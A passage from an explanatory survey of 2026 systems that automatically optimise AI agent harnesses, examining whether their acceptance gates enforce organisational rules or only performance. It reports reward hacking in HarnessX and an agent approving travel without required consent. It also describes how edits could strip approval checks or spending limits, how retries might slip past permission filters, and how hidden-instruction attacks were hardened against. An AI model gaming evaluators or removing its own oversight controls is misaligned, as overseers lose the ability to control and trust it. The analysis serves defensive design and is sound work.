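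An authorisation rule is different because the shop's agent either has permission to read a customer's record or does not. If the agent stays within its permissions on 93 per cent of tasks, it breaches them on the other 7 per cent, and a rise to 95 per cent doesn't make the remaining breaches acceptable. Once the agent complies every time, a search can't improve compliance any further, so a limit that gives no credit beyond compliance loses nothing.

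The distinction between a limit and a goal is less clear when nobody can enforce a rule directly. If the shop relies on a language model to judge which records fall outside a task, a search can reduce the rate of breaches, and it makes sense to reward a lower rate. But the shop should still not let faster bug repairs make up for a breach. In its formal description of how an agent changes, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, gives each proposed change a score for usefulness and a separate condition covering the evidence of safety and authorisation that the change needs before adoption.

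*Harmony Harness* has little bearing on rules of this second kind, because its constraint, a minimum average score, was a tested limit. Yu and colleagues mention an external check that blocks an agent's actions before they happen, but they did not test one. Their comparison therefore does not show how a structural limit, such as the shop's payment card, would affect a search.

### Limits and goals in the same search

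Several systems from 2026 combine a limit with a goal. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two most clearly. Its limit is a formal specification that the agent must satisfy on every valid input, and its goal is to do the task as well as possible. The optimiser writes the agent as a program, and a verifier must prove that the program meets the specification. Whenever the program calls a language model, it checks the answer against a contract. If the answer fails, the program calls the model again, and after repeated failures it returns a fallback that the verifier has already shown to comply.

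This suits authorisation rules well. One test simulated an airline's customer service, with policies on matters such as refunds and booking changes. Using a small model, Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 52.6 per cent of the tasks with no violations, 13.2 percentage points more than the best comparison system. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the specification helped performance by ruling out shortcuts, which forced the search to find better programs. Compliance had a drawback, however, because the fallback supplied the final output in 21.6 per cent of the airline cases and solved only 5.4 per cent of tasks by itself. The proof also covers only what the specification states, and it relies on people getting the checkers right.

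*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), which searches over harness code, combines fixed limits with a safety goal more loosely. Fixed checks reject candidates that use banned operations, and a sandbox limits what the rest can do. Safe behaviour towards users counts as much as accuracy in the score. The tests included requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular user, such as buying alcohol for someone with hepatitis, and the score rewarded both helping with the harmless versions and refusing the dangerous ones. The search reached 0.781 on this measure, compared with 0.569 for a search that optimised accuracy alone. With equal weights, a gain in accuracy can still offset an equal loss in safety, but no gain in score can offset a violation of the code checks or the sandbox limits.

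*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) addresses searches that start with a prompt that exceeds the limits. Its prompt optimiser gives each limit a weight, raises the weight while the best prompts exceed the limit, and lowers it when they are below the limit with a margin. The paper reports tests in three areas of customer service with two models, with limits on transfers to human staff, unnecessary tool use and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of area and model. Methods that used a fixed weighted score, or kept every prompt that no other prompt beat on all measures, met every limit in at most one combination.

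This is almost the reverse of the ranking in *Harmony Harness*, but the two results are compatible. An organisation that knows what level it needs may never reach it by searching for good trade-offs, because a prompt can be an excellent compromise and still exceed every limit. When more is always better, a fixed threshold ends the search too early. CAPO's limits apply to averages over a set of test cases, and Dong and colleagues say the method does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

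A search can also make usefulness the limit and security the goal. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. A candidate harness could not become the parent of later ones if it was less useful than the original. Among the rest, the search favoured those with the best balance of security and usefulness, and it later added new attacks designed to beat the strongest harnesses. Successful attacks fell from 282 to 17 out of 560, while tasks completed under attack rose from 202 to 219.

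The minimum for usefulness is meant to stop a harness from appearing safe by refusing everything, a problem that *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) points out. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, guard against the same problem when training a model's weights. They first discard examples that fall below minimum levels for usefulness, willingness to help and valid use of tools. They then choose among the rest with a score that penalises the largest weighted shortfall, much as the Tchebycheff rule does.

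For the shop, 17 successful attacks in 560 would be a large improvement, but any one of them could involve an unauthorised payment, which the card limit would still have to stop. This kind of search could run with the card limit in place, without weakening it, and would make attempts to overspend rarer.

A minimum can also move upwards as the system improves. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), a candidate replaces the current harness only if its score rises by a set margin and a separate check shows no loss of safety, usefulness or reliability compared with that harness. Each accepted version then sets the standard for the next, which partly answers the objection that a threshold stops driving improvement once a candidate has met it.

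With a moving minimum, small losses can accumulate because tests can miss them. If each version were 1 per cent less safe than the one before, a gate that compared only neighbouring versions might never detect the decline, but *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that the total loss after 50 versions would be about 40 per cent. An organisation can guard against this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed minimum that only people can change.

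## HARBOR and HarnessX: acceptance gates that protect the score

Researchers who build optimisers sometimes describe part of the acceptance gate as a safety check when it protects only performance. Such a check is useful, because an edit can easily make a working agent worse. But a performance safeguard rejects candidates that solve fewer tasks, whereas a policy safeguard rejects candidates that break an organisation's rules, however many tasks they solve. HARBOR, which a team at JPMorgan Chase published in April 2026, and HarnessX, which followed in June, both have carefully designed performance safeguards, but neither system's gate tests candidates against an organisation's policy.

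### How HARBOR searches

In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) tuned a coding agent using nine switches that turn ready-made features on and off. The features included a store of earlier tool results, a memory that carries notes between sessions, compression of long conversations, and a self-evaluation step in which the model reviews its answer before submitting it.

Nine switches allow 512 combinations. A full test on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 took about two hours and 1.5 million tokens. The team's token budget allowed five to ten tests a week, so trying every combination would have taken one to two years.

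HARBOR therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for searching when each test is expensive:

1. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any combination c, the model gives a predicted pass rate μ(c) and a standard deviation σ(c), which expresses the uncertainty of the prediction.
2. It discards combinations that fail the safety check.
3. From the rest, it picks the one that promises the most improvement for the cost of testing it.
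4. It tests that combination on 8, 22, 44 or all 89 tasks and adds the result to the data.

The search repeats these steps until its budget runs out, then returns the combinations with the best trade-offs between pass rate and running cost.

### The safety check as a chance constraint

The safety check is a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Here the condition is that the pass rate must not fall far below that of the baseline, the agent with all nine switches off. HARBOR considers a combination only if

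μ(c) − z·σ(c) ≥ R₀ − δ

R₀ is the baseline's pass rate, δ is the loss that people are willing to tolerate, and z sets how sure they want to be. The left side is the predicted pass rate minus a margin for uncertainty, and the rule requires it to be no more than δ below the baseline. With z at 1.28, the model must give at least a 90 per cent probability that the pass rate is above R₀ − δ.

The baseline solved 15 of the 89 tasks, so R₀ is 0.169. If δ is 0.02, the minimum is 0.149, or about 13 tasks. Take a candidate with a predicted pass rate of 0.19, which is better than the baseline. If its standard deviation is 0.04, the cautious estimate is 0.19 − 1.28 × 0.04 = 0.139, and HARBOR rejects it. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the estimate is 0.152, and HARBOR accepts it. (The baseline is real, but δ, z and the candidate's figures are illustrative.)

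Sengupta and Wang took the rule from work on tuning controllers, where a bad setting can damage a machine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a paper on robots and similar systems, cites a related gate from 2015 that guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, that a newly learned behaviour would perform above a minimum.

The rule sensibly uses a fixed baseline, which prevents small losses from building up. The stated probability is only as good as the statistical model, as Sengupta and Wang acknowledge. But like the formula that Meta-Harness maximises, the rule takes no account of how the agent solves its tasks, so a candidate that skips every approval gets no penalty.

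### What the search achieved

Before running HARBOR, the team spent four rounds adding published techniques by hand. All results below come from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

| Configuration | Tasks solved, out of 89 |
|---|---|
| All nine switches off | 15 |
| Hand tuning, round B: five switches on | 17 |
| Hand tuning, round C: self-evaluation added | 13 |
| Hand tuning, round D: three other techniques added to round B | 12 |
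| HARBOR: two switches on | 17 |

The drop in round C came mainly from the self-evaluation step, where the small model often changed right answers to wrong ones. In round D, a feature that shortened long outputs ran before tool results were saved, so the store kept summaries and the agent later lacked details it needed.

HARBOR matched the best hand-tuned version with fewer features, but the evidence that it improved on the baseline is weak. Chance could move a score by about three tasks in either direction. The five combinations tested in full solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks, an average of 16.6. In the runs that scored 15 and 19, the selected features never ran, so Sengupta and Wang treat the 19 as luck. The search was more useful for avoiding bad combinations and for exposing features that were switched on but did nothing.

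It is hard to tell how much of this the safety check achieved. Sengupta and Wang credit it with ruling out combinations like those of rounds C and D, but the search started with the logs of those rounds, which already contained evidence against them. In a separate run that began with a spread of 13 combinations, the check rejected nothing in 19 tests. That run returned a combination of five switches, including two of the three techniques from round D, because the combination solved 2 of 8 tasks. The baseline had solved none of those 8, which shows how unreliable a minimum standard is when it is based on such a small sample.

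### Why policy stayed out of the search

The agent that HARBOR tuned has its own controls. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, describe it as a Python translation of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the agent uses a tool, a permission program compares the request with configured patterns, a language model called the guardian assesses the risk, and the user may have to approve the request. A sandbox separately limits access to files and the network.

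These controls check whether the agent may take a particular action, which HARBOR's safety check does not. None of the nine switches studied turned them off. However, the guardian has its own switch, on by default, in the same system of about 35 switches that controls the agent's other optional features. HARBOR's method works with any set of switches, and its formal description allows for about 40 dimensions. The policy controls stayed out of the search because Sengupta and Wang chose to study nine performance features, and the acceptance rule would not have kept them out.

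Wang and Sengupta report that the Python version solved 42.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks and the original 47.5 per cent, and attribute part of the difference to safety refusals that the original did not have. If the guardian caused any of those refusals, switching it off would probably raise the score. If a later team added the guardian to the search, HARBOR's check would then accept switching it off more readily, because the predicted pass rate would be higher.

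Another switch, also on by default, makes the agent retry a refused action with different parameters. Wang and Sengupta list it among features that keep long sessions on course. Retrying may often be harmless, for instance when the first request had a typo, but it could also help the agent find a version of a forbidden command that the permission check doesn't recognise. A search that measured only completed tasks could not distinguish these cases.

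Even the nine performance features may affect policy. A memory that keeps notes between sessions could copy a customer's address from one bug report into another, which would break the online shop's rule about customer data. Leaving the obvious controls out of the search space is a good start, but somebody still has to consider how the remaining switches affect compliance with the rules.

### Typed edits in HarnessX

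*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets its optimiser change much more, because the optimiser can write new code. It builds a harness from small components called processors. Each processor runs at one of eight points in the agent's work, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns its result.

Every edit must conform to types, which specify what kind of information a component receives and returns. A processor that runs before a tool call receives the call as an event and must either pass on an event of the same type or block the call. The optimiser can therefore insert, replace or remove one processor without breaking the connections to the others. Some information is read-only at certain points, and the program stops with an error if a processor tries to change it.

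The part of HarnessX that proposes and selects edits is called AEGIS. One language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, works through four stages:

1. The Digester condenses the records of the latest runs, turning about 10 million tokens into about 10,000 on one benchmark.
2. The Planner identifies recurring failures and approaches that earlier rounds have not tried.
3. The Evolver writes candidates, each with a manifest that lists the changed files and the tasks it should fix or might break.
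4. The Critic compares these claims with the evidence and ranks the candidates, or recommends no change.

A deterministic gate, made of ordinary code with no language model, then applies four checks. The manifest must be complete, the configuration must be in a standard form, any new code must pass a smoke test (a short trial to check that it runs), and the candidate must not fail any task that an earlier version solved. As in PROCTOR, a language model's approval cannot override a mechanical rejection.

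Chen and colleagues ran the search on five benchmarks with three models as the agent. The score rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 44.0 points, for the small model Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks. These figures use each run's best round and count a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. There was no held-out set, so the figures probably overstate the gain on new tasks.

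### What the gate let through

Chen and colleagues call the rule against losing solved tasks the seesaw constraint. It is a non-regression gate. *DarwinX* has a similar gate, which admits a new harness only if it solves more tasks without losing others. Such gates are stricter than comparing averages, because new successes cannot make up for lost ones. The seesaw constraint still did not prevent large losses in HarnessX. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the score peaked at 73.8 per cent in the fourth round and had fallen to 49.5 per cent by the fifteenth.

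Chen and colleagues attribute this to the two attempts per task. If an edit lowers an agent's chance of solving a task from 90 to 60 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls only from 99 to 84 per cent. The gate will usually detect no change, and the losses from many such edits can add up. The experiment's settings also include a 5 per cent threshold below which single-round changes count as noise, which fits poorly with a rule that rejects an edit for losing even one task.

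Keeping separate harnesses for different groups of tasks solved much of the problem. The GAIA score then reached 87.4 per cent and had not declined by the end. A simpler optimiser that used one model session per round reached 86.4 per cent, also with separate harnesses, so dividing the work into four stages made little difference to accuracy.

*TAME* (2026) proves that a fixed standard limits this kind of decline. If a gate compares performance in every task category with its starting level, the total loss in a category cannot exceed the allowed margin plus twice the estimation error, however many updates the gate accepts. HARBOR's fixed baseline applies the same idea to a single overall score. HarnessX's record of solved tasks should also help, but with two attempts per task the estimation error can be large.

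The failure analysis also found reward hacking. In the tenth round on GAIA with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the optimiser added a tool for reading Wikipedia articles, which the existing web tool had been returning empty. The score rose from 74.8 to 79.6 per cent. Most of the newly solved tasks were real successes, but the agent passed some by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the evaluator accepted. The gate did not block the change, because false successes don't make previously solved tasks fail.

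Chen and colleagues found the problem in the run records one round later. The Planner flagged it in the following round, and the optimiser restricted the tool to tasks where a second source could confirm the result. The detailed records were useful here, but the first version had already passed the gate. An organisation that released each accepted version automatically would have used the flawed one in the meantime.

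In τ³-Bench, the agent acts as a customer-service assistant with a written policy, and the score measures compliance with it. The search raised GPT-5.4's average score from 76.2 to 90.7 per cent, so optimisation can improve policy compliance when the evaluator measures it. On the telecommunications tasks with Sonnet, however, the optimiser kept adding reminders to the agent's instructions until they conflicted. Compliance fell from 100 per cent in the fourth round to 94.7 per cent by the sixth and 80.7 per cent in the seventh. The Critic had noted that the last five accepted edits were all of the same kind, but approved another one anyway. Later edits restored compliance to 99.1 per cent.

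### What protects "control and safety"

Chen and colleagues divide a harness into nine dimensions. One is "evaluation and reward", which determines how the system judges results. Another is "control and safety", which contains rules to keep the agent from looping, overspending or drifting from the user's intent. The project's web page, Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026), presents all nine as open to editing, and the full paper confirms that the optimiser edited all of them during the experiments.

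The benchmark score has some protection. A fixed evaluator grades the runs, so the editable "evaluation and reward" dimension probably refers to the harness's checks on its own work. For software repair tasks, the system installs the reference tests before the agent's changes and blocks the agent from writing to test files.

The "control and safety" dimension has no comparable protection. The type rules explicitly let a processor change a tool call's approval flag before the tool runs. A processor that approved every command would have the correct type and pass the smoke test, and its manifest could be complete and accurate. It would also be unlikely to make a solved task fail, since it only removes obstacles. The manifest has fields for changed files and affected tasks but none for permissions, data access or records. The Critic is instructed to check whether an edit interferes with existing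 components, so it might notice such a change, but it isn't instructed to check whether the edit complies with anybody's rules.

The edit that added the Wikipedia tool also removed a processor that managed the agent's budget, because the previous round's changes to that processor had lowered the score. This was probably a reasonable reversal of a recent experiment, and it broke no organisation's rule. But the gate would also treat removing a processor that enforced the shop's £50 spending limit as an ordinary edit, and would accept it if no previously solved task failed.

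Chen and colleagues write that the gate preserves "safety properties", by which they mean "no regression, no unaudited edits", even if the language models make mistakes. Their ethics section mentions human approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, but they did not use it in the experiments. Every accepted edit has a record and a version to return to, which would help a reviewer looking for changes to the rules.

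### Adding a policy check to HARBOR

A policy check for HARBOR would start with the search space. People would fix the guardian, the sandbox settings and the retry switch before the search began, so that no combination could change them. For rules that the remaining features might affect, the search would also need a measured violation rate. Let μᵥ(c) be the predicted share of tasks on which a combination breaks a rule, and σᵥ(c) the uncertainty of that prediction. The additional condition would be

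μᵥ(c) + z·σᵥ(c) ≤ L

The uncertainty is now added, because a cautious estimate of a violation rate errs on the high side. People set the limit L in advance, and it should not be the baseline's own violation rate. Otherwise, a baseline that breaks a rule on 5 per cent of tasks would make 5 per cent acceptable.

Terminal-Bench cannot measure this, because its score only records whether the agent finished the job. The shop would need tasks in which breaking a rule helps, such as a repair that goes faster on a rented server costing £60. A program outside the harness would have to record purchases, deleted logs and database queries.

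The small tests that make HARBOR practical would be of little use here. If a combination completes 8 tasks without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 89 clean tasks, it could still be as high as 3.3 per cent. The statistical model can narrow this range by using results from similar combinations, but only if those combinations behave alike. The shop would still need the payment card to block overspending, and could use the measured rate to estimate how often the agent attempts it.

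Strict gates also slow improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a simulated pushing task in which a gate with a very conservative confidence bound accepted no updates. A gate with a statistical test suited to pass-or-fail results accepted 31.6 per cent of the same updates, using 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, accepting every update led to better learning than either gate. These results support choosing the statistics carefully and perhaps relaxing a performance gate, but they don't justify accepting updates that break a rule.

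### Adding a policy check to HarnessX

HarnessX could protect the approval flag with the program it already uses to make some information read-only. That program could let processors refuse a tool call but prevent them from approving one that the organisation's own permission check had refused. This check would have to run outside the editable harness, as Xu advises.

The gate would also need a fifth check, of the actual code changes. If a candidate altered a permission, a spending control or the logging, the gate would hold it for human approval, regardless of its manifest. The manifest could still help the reviewer, but the check should not depend on it because the optimiser writes it.

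Policy tests would have to count attempts differently from task tests. Counting a task as passed if either of two attempts succeeds is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can do something. If policy tests were scored the same way, an agent that broke a rule on half of its attempts would have a 75 per cent chance of passing each test. The gate should instead reject a candidate if any attempt contains a violation.

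When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, HarnessX can keep it in a new harness that handles only the tasks it helps. If the gate treated policy tests like other tasks, a candidate that broke a rule could survive in a harness that was never run on the relevant test, so every harness would have to pass all the policy tests. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recommends that safety analysis separate an update's effects on memory, instructions and tools, because these can interact. A new memory and a new tool that are each harmless might together let the agent send stored customer data to an outside service, so the tests have to cover the assembled harness as well as each edit.

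Some recent gates do include policy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes RegenHarness, a system for robot agents that accepts a change only if the change preserves safety requirements, passes regression tests, improves a measure chosen in advance and is authorised for release. The program that proposes changes cannot weaken this rule. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) also prevents the optimiser from editing the acceptance criteria, and checks the gate's logic on all 72 possible inputs. This check is strong evidence that the gate decides as intended from the test results it receives, but it cannot show that those results are correct.

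*SAHOO* (2026) keeps the two kinds of safeguard separate. It estimates the risk that quality will fall below its earlier best, and it halts the search when a candidate violates the constraints. As written, however, the halt applies only when the constraint-preservation score reaches zero, which means the system has broken several critical constraints. For the shop, one unauthorised payment should be enough to reject a candidate.

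## HarnessBank, Praxa and Microsoft Foundry: what may be edited and who releases it

HarnessX lets its optimiser edit every part of the harness and relies on a gate to reject bad edits. Other systems from 2026 lock some parts against editing before the search begins. HarnessBank locks the parts that would make scores incomparable if edited, and Praxa also locks the parts that give an agent its authority. Microsoft Foundry, a commercial platform for building agents, lets a developer decide whether the winning candidate replaces the agent in use.

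### HarnessBank's kernel and mutable surface

Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, divide a harness H into an immutable kernel K and a mutable surface X:

H = K ∪ X, K ∩ X = ∅

Every part of the harness belongs to either the kernel or the surface, but not both. The kernel can contain the code that evaluates candidates, keeps records, runs the search and connects the components. The surface contains whatever the optimiser may change, which Luo and colleagues sort into prompts, added knowledge, runtime code and configuration.

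The only reason Luo and colleagues give for the division is to keep comparisons valid. If a candidate could alter the evaluator, its score would not be comparable with its parent's. That is a good reason to protect the evaluator, but it doesn't require protecting anything else, and they don't list permission rules among the kernel's contents. In the online shop's harness, the permission check is runtime code and the £50 limit is probably a configuration value, so both would fall on the mutable surface unless the shop's team moved them into the kernel. The team could do this without changing the search method, because the search considers only the harnesses it can reach by editing X.

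### How HarnessBank checks an improvement

HarnessBank is stricter than most searches about what counts as an improvement. In each round the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the failures of the best harness so far and writes several new versions. Each version runs on a sample of the training tasks and then has to pass these checks in order:

1. **Validity.** The results must be complete. If a sandbox crashes or a test program times out, HarnessBank repairs the problem and tries again, so that the candidate doesn't get the blame.
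2. **Activation.** The new code must run at least once, and it sends a signal when it does.
3. **Significance.** The gain over the parent must be larger than chance would easily produce.

The paper's introduction counts a fourth check, that the candidate beats its parent, but the significance check already requires this.

For the significance check, the evaluator runs both harnesses several times on each task and takes the difference between their average scores. If these differences have mean d and standard deviation s over n tasks, the candidate passes when

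z = d / (s / √n) ≥ 1.96

Suppose the sample has 40 tasks and s is 0.30. An average gain of 0.08 gives a z of about 1.7 and fails, while a gain of 0.10 gives about 2.1 and passes. A candidate with no real effect has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If sixty such candidates are tested and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 78 per cent. HarnessBank reduces this risk by running the candidates that pass on the full training set. It also scores the final candidate only once on held-out tasks, so the number of candidates tried cannot inflate the reported result.

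An archive called the gene bank keeps the best surviving harness for each combination of the part changed and the failure the change is meant to fix. For example, it might hold a harness whose runtime code recovers when the model uses up its thinking budget and returns nothing. The optimiser can later combine changes from different harnesses in the archive.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model, held-out scores rose on all seven benchmarks. The gains ranged from 5.1 percentage points on software repair to 15.4 on AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps. Every gain was statistically significant except the one on software repair, because that benchmark had only 26 held-out tasks.

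Luo and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for comparison, and it made a significant gain on one of five benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark it chose a harness slightly worse than the original. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its lack of gates. However, they describe Qwen3.6-27B as both the agent and the optimiser in the comparison runs, whereas HarnessBank's optimiser was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This may explain part of the difference in results.

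Their test of the significance check is more informative. When they removed it on Terminal-Bench 2, the final harness scored the same. But two useless changes, one of which never ran, entered the archive, and the search continued to its maximum number of rounds instead of stopping after ten. On this evidence, the check mainly prevents wasted effort.

Luo and colleagues write that a wrong diagnosis by the optimiser leads at most to a rejected candidate, "never a bad harness". This is true if a bad harness means one with a low score. But a candidate that let the shop's agent skip approvals could still give valid results, run its new code and produce a significant gain.

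They also found that Gemini 3 Flash tended to reason too little on competition mathematics, and a change that made it reason more raised its score by 15.3 points. Changing the same setting in the wrong direction lowered a large Qwen model's score by 15.7 points. Approval of a harness therefore applies to one particular model, and a team that replaces the model has to test again.

### Praxa's closed list

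*From Proposal to Verified Effect* describes Praxa, an agent harness by the independent researcher Stefan Creadore. Praxa treats whatever an optimiser writes as an untrusted proposal. The optimiser may change how the agent's roles are grouped, the instructions for each role, how roles hand work to one another, and how many such steps a job takes. It may not change:

- the tools and the credentials for using them
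- spending budgets and approval policy
- the boundaries between customers' accounts, or the limits on memory
- the model
- the mechanism that judges and releases candidates

Most of these items have nothing to do with fair scoring. They determine what the agent has authority to do.

Further protection applies whenever the agent tries to act. The model can only propose an action. A separate program called a broker holds the passwords and carries the action out, and it does so only if the admission rule allows it:

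A = I ∧ T ∧ S ∧ C ∧ B ∧ R ∧ F

Each letter stands for a true-or-false condition, and the action is denied if any condition is false. Wording in the prompt cannot override the result, because Praxa's server determines the identity, account and scope itself.

Praxa limits the choice of tools in a similar way. It starts with seven lists of permitted tools, which come from the runtime, the agent's role, the skill in use, the user, the customer account, the workflow and the environment. The agent gets only the tools that appear on all seven, minus a set D of explicit denials:

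available tools = (T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ T₇) \ D

Adding another layer can shorten this list but never lengthen it. If the shop denies its agent a tool for deleting files, a new skill that names the tool doesn't restore access to it.

A new version of the harness goes through four states: candidate, qualified, reviewed and active. For each step, Praxa records the exact code, the test conditions, a digital fingerprint of the evidence and who made the decision. A benchmark result can help a candidate qualify but cannot make it active.

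### One change, from proposal to purchase

Suppose the shop runs its coding agent on Praxa, with one role that reproduces bugs and another that repairs them. The optimiser proposes merging the two roles, which saves a handoff, and adding an instruction to rent a larger server whenever the tests run slowly. Praxa allows edits to both role groupings and instructions, so it accepts the proposal as a candidate.

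The candidate then runs on a set of test jobs. If none of them has slow tests, the new instruction never applies. The merged role uses fewer tokens, nothing breaks a rule, and the candidate qualifies. A careful reviewer would probably notice the sentence about renting servers and ask for it to be removed. Suppose the reviewer misses it and the candidate becomes active.

Some days later the tests run slowly, and the agent asks to rent a server for £60. If server rental is missing from any of the seven lists, the agent has no tool for making the purchase. If the tool is available, the admission rule gives this result:

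| Term | Condition | Request for a £60 server |
|---|---|---|
| I | Praxa has confirmed who is making the request | True |
| T | The request belongs to the right account and user | True |
| S | The agent's delegated scope covers the action | True |
| C | Any consent or approval that the action needs exists | False |
| B | Enough budget remains | True |
| R | The permission is current and nobody has withdrawn it | True |
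| F | Policy allows this kind of action on this target | True |

The shop requires approval above £50, and nobody has given it, so Praxa denies the request. If a manager approves the purchase, the approval covers only that exact purchase, not a later reworded version. If the seller's reply then doesn't arrive, Praxa marks the purchase as uncertain until it can check the seller's records, which helps prevent the agent from renting a second server.

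The reviewer's mistake therefore causes a refused request instead of an unauthorised payment. The R term also addresses the failure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced, in which programs kept using a permission after someone withdrew it. Rules that the shop cannot express as conditions get less protection. For example, if no condition can identify which customer records fall outside a task, Praxa will admit a request for the wrong record as long as the agent's scope covers the database.

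### What Praxa has tested

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* compares the original with a candidate that a person had written in advance. The configured optimiser never ran, and Creadore does not claim to have shown that governed search works. The original and the candidate each completed all 180 trials without breaking a protected rule, and the candidate used 37 per cent fewer tokens.

Of those 180 trials, 150 followed fixed program logic and only 30 involved a model. Even if they were independent, 30 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The comparison came after several rounds of debugging, and the tests used a stand-in for the version that would serve real users. In one earlier run, the gate rejected a candidate over a protected measure and kept the original.

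By July 2026, Praxa had released nothing through its review process, and Creadore had not begun a planned test of 420 attack and fault scenarios, including forged authority and tampered release records. The code that enforces authority is private, so outsiders can inspect the design and the summary results but cannot repeat the tests. For now, Praxa is a detailed and sensible design with tests of its separate parts. It provides no evidence about how much an optimiser could still achieve under such restrictions.

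### Three views of what people must fix

Designers of these systems disagree about how much people need to decide in advance. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) argue that people should fix an "optimization contract" and leave everything else to the optimiser. The contract covers the objective, the starting text, the agent's model, the data and operations that the optimiser may use, the budget, the evaluator and a sealed final test. The optimiser decides which evidence to read, what to change, which version to return and when to stop. A program checks each of the optimiser's requests against the contract.

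They tested this on skills, which are written instructions that an agent consults while working, and compared it with two existing methods. SkillOpt makes small edits in fixed stages, and GEPA follows a set evolutionary procedure. With GPT-5.5 as the optimiser, the free method won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points. It used a median of 34.3 per cent of the budget that SkillOpt's plan allowed for running the agent. With a medium-sized optimiser, SkillOpt did better than the free method on both tasks tested, and a small optimiser couldn't issue a single valid command under the free method.

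So a capable optimiser can have a great deal of freedom within limits it cannot change. This weakens the objection that fixed limits must hold back a search, at least when the limits concern data, budget and evaluation. However, the contract restricts how the optimiser searches, not what the finished text may tell the agent to do. A new skill could advise the shop's agent to split a £90 purchase into two payments and still satisfy every term of the contract. To prevent this, the shop would have to add its own rules.

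In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrow the phrase "separation of powers" for EvoTrias, a system that evolves computer programs. A control program governs, a coding agent proposes, and a private evaluator judges. Governance here means steering the search, for instance by choosing which earlier program to build on and which lessons to record. Most writing about AI uses the word to mean rules and accountability. People write the task and its constraints at the start but hold none of the three powers.

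The experiments support keeping the check separate from the optimiser. Ai and colleagues ran three search systems on a signal-processing task, with and without access to the evaluator's code. Access raised the official score by 0.093 on average. The advantage was about 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds, but only 0.009 on new kinds of signal, where two of the three systems did worse with access than without it. One of those two, EvoTrias, scored 0.803 with access and 0.733 without it on the official test, but 0.721 and 0.741 on the new kinds of signal. Somewhat less than half of the average gain was therefore specific to the visible test cases, and most of the rest disappeared when the kind of signal changed.

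They also let the coding agent steer the search, with everything else unchanged. Its score on the same task averaged 0.639, compared with 0.760 under the control program, and it used more tokens. Dividing the work is therefore more efficient, but a candidate that broke an organisation's rules would still pass through all three powers unless somebody had written those rules into the task.

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes HarnessOpt, a system that runs inside a code editor. HarnessOpt first collects the failures of an existing harness. A language model then proposes a redesign of the tools, the prompt, the control loop, the agent's memory and the way the agent writes code. The user has to approve this redesign before HarnessOpt changes any code. In later rounds, the optimiser edits the harness without asking for approval.

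Shen and colleagues justify the approval step on technical grounds, arguing that a search starting from an unstable harness can quickly break its own tools. In later rounds, the optimiser may edit only files on an approved list, every candidate runs in a sandbox and must pass a short trial before full testing, and the system can undo any edit. With GPT-5.4-nano, the method reached an accuracy of 0.776 on a spreadsheet benchmark, compared with 0.662 for optimised skills alone.

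For an organisation, the approval comes too early, because the user approves the harness before the search changes it and nobody has to approve the final version. If the shop's permission check were in an editable file, an edit in the fifth round could remove it without further approval. A second approval after the last round would take one more prompt in the editor, and the user could compare the final harness with the approved one.

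### What Microsoft's optimiser can change

Microsoft's commercial platform Foundry offers the kind of approval that HarnessOpt lacks. It includes an optimiser for agents that companies run there. According to Microsoft's engineering article *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* (June 2026), the optimiser can change an agent's instructions, skills, tool definitions and model. Other Microsoft descriptions are narrower. The *Agent optimizer overview* mentions mainly instructions and skills, and on its developer blog Microsoft (2026) says users can choose between instructions, skills and the model. The optimiser was still in preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). Earlier in the year, Microsoft advised against using the preview for production work.

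The engineering article describes an agent that approves business travel. The agent approved a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's consent because it never called the tool that checks the department's budget. When a developer added a rule about expensive trips, the agent began to escalate emergency travel that it should have allowed. Further rewording fixed that case but broke two others.

The optimiser automates this trial and error. A separate model, called the reflector, reads the failed runs and proposes specific changes. All candidates run on the same tasks with the same evaluators. Each gets separate scores for qualities such as policy compliance, cost awareness and correct routing, and a combined score from 0 to 1. Foundry sorts the candidates by score. In Microsoft's example, the winner had new instructions that set an explicit limit of $3,000 and listed when to escalate, and it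 sent the $4,800 trip to a vice-president.

Optimisation improved compliance here because the evaluator measured compliance. But if the combined score is an average, a candidate that breaks policy more often can still rank first by doing better on cost and routing. A developer can see this in the separate scores, but has to decide whether to reject the top-ranked candidate.

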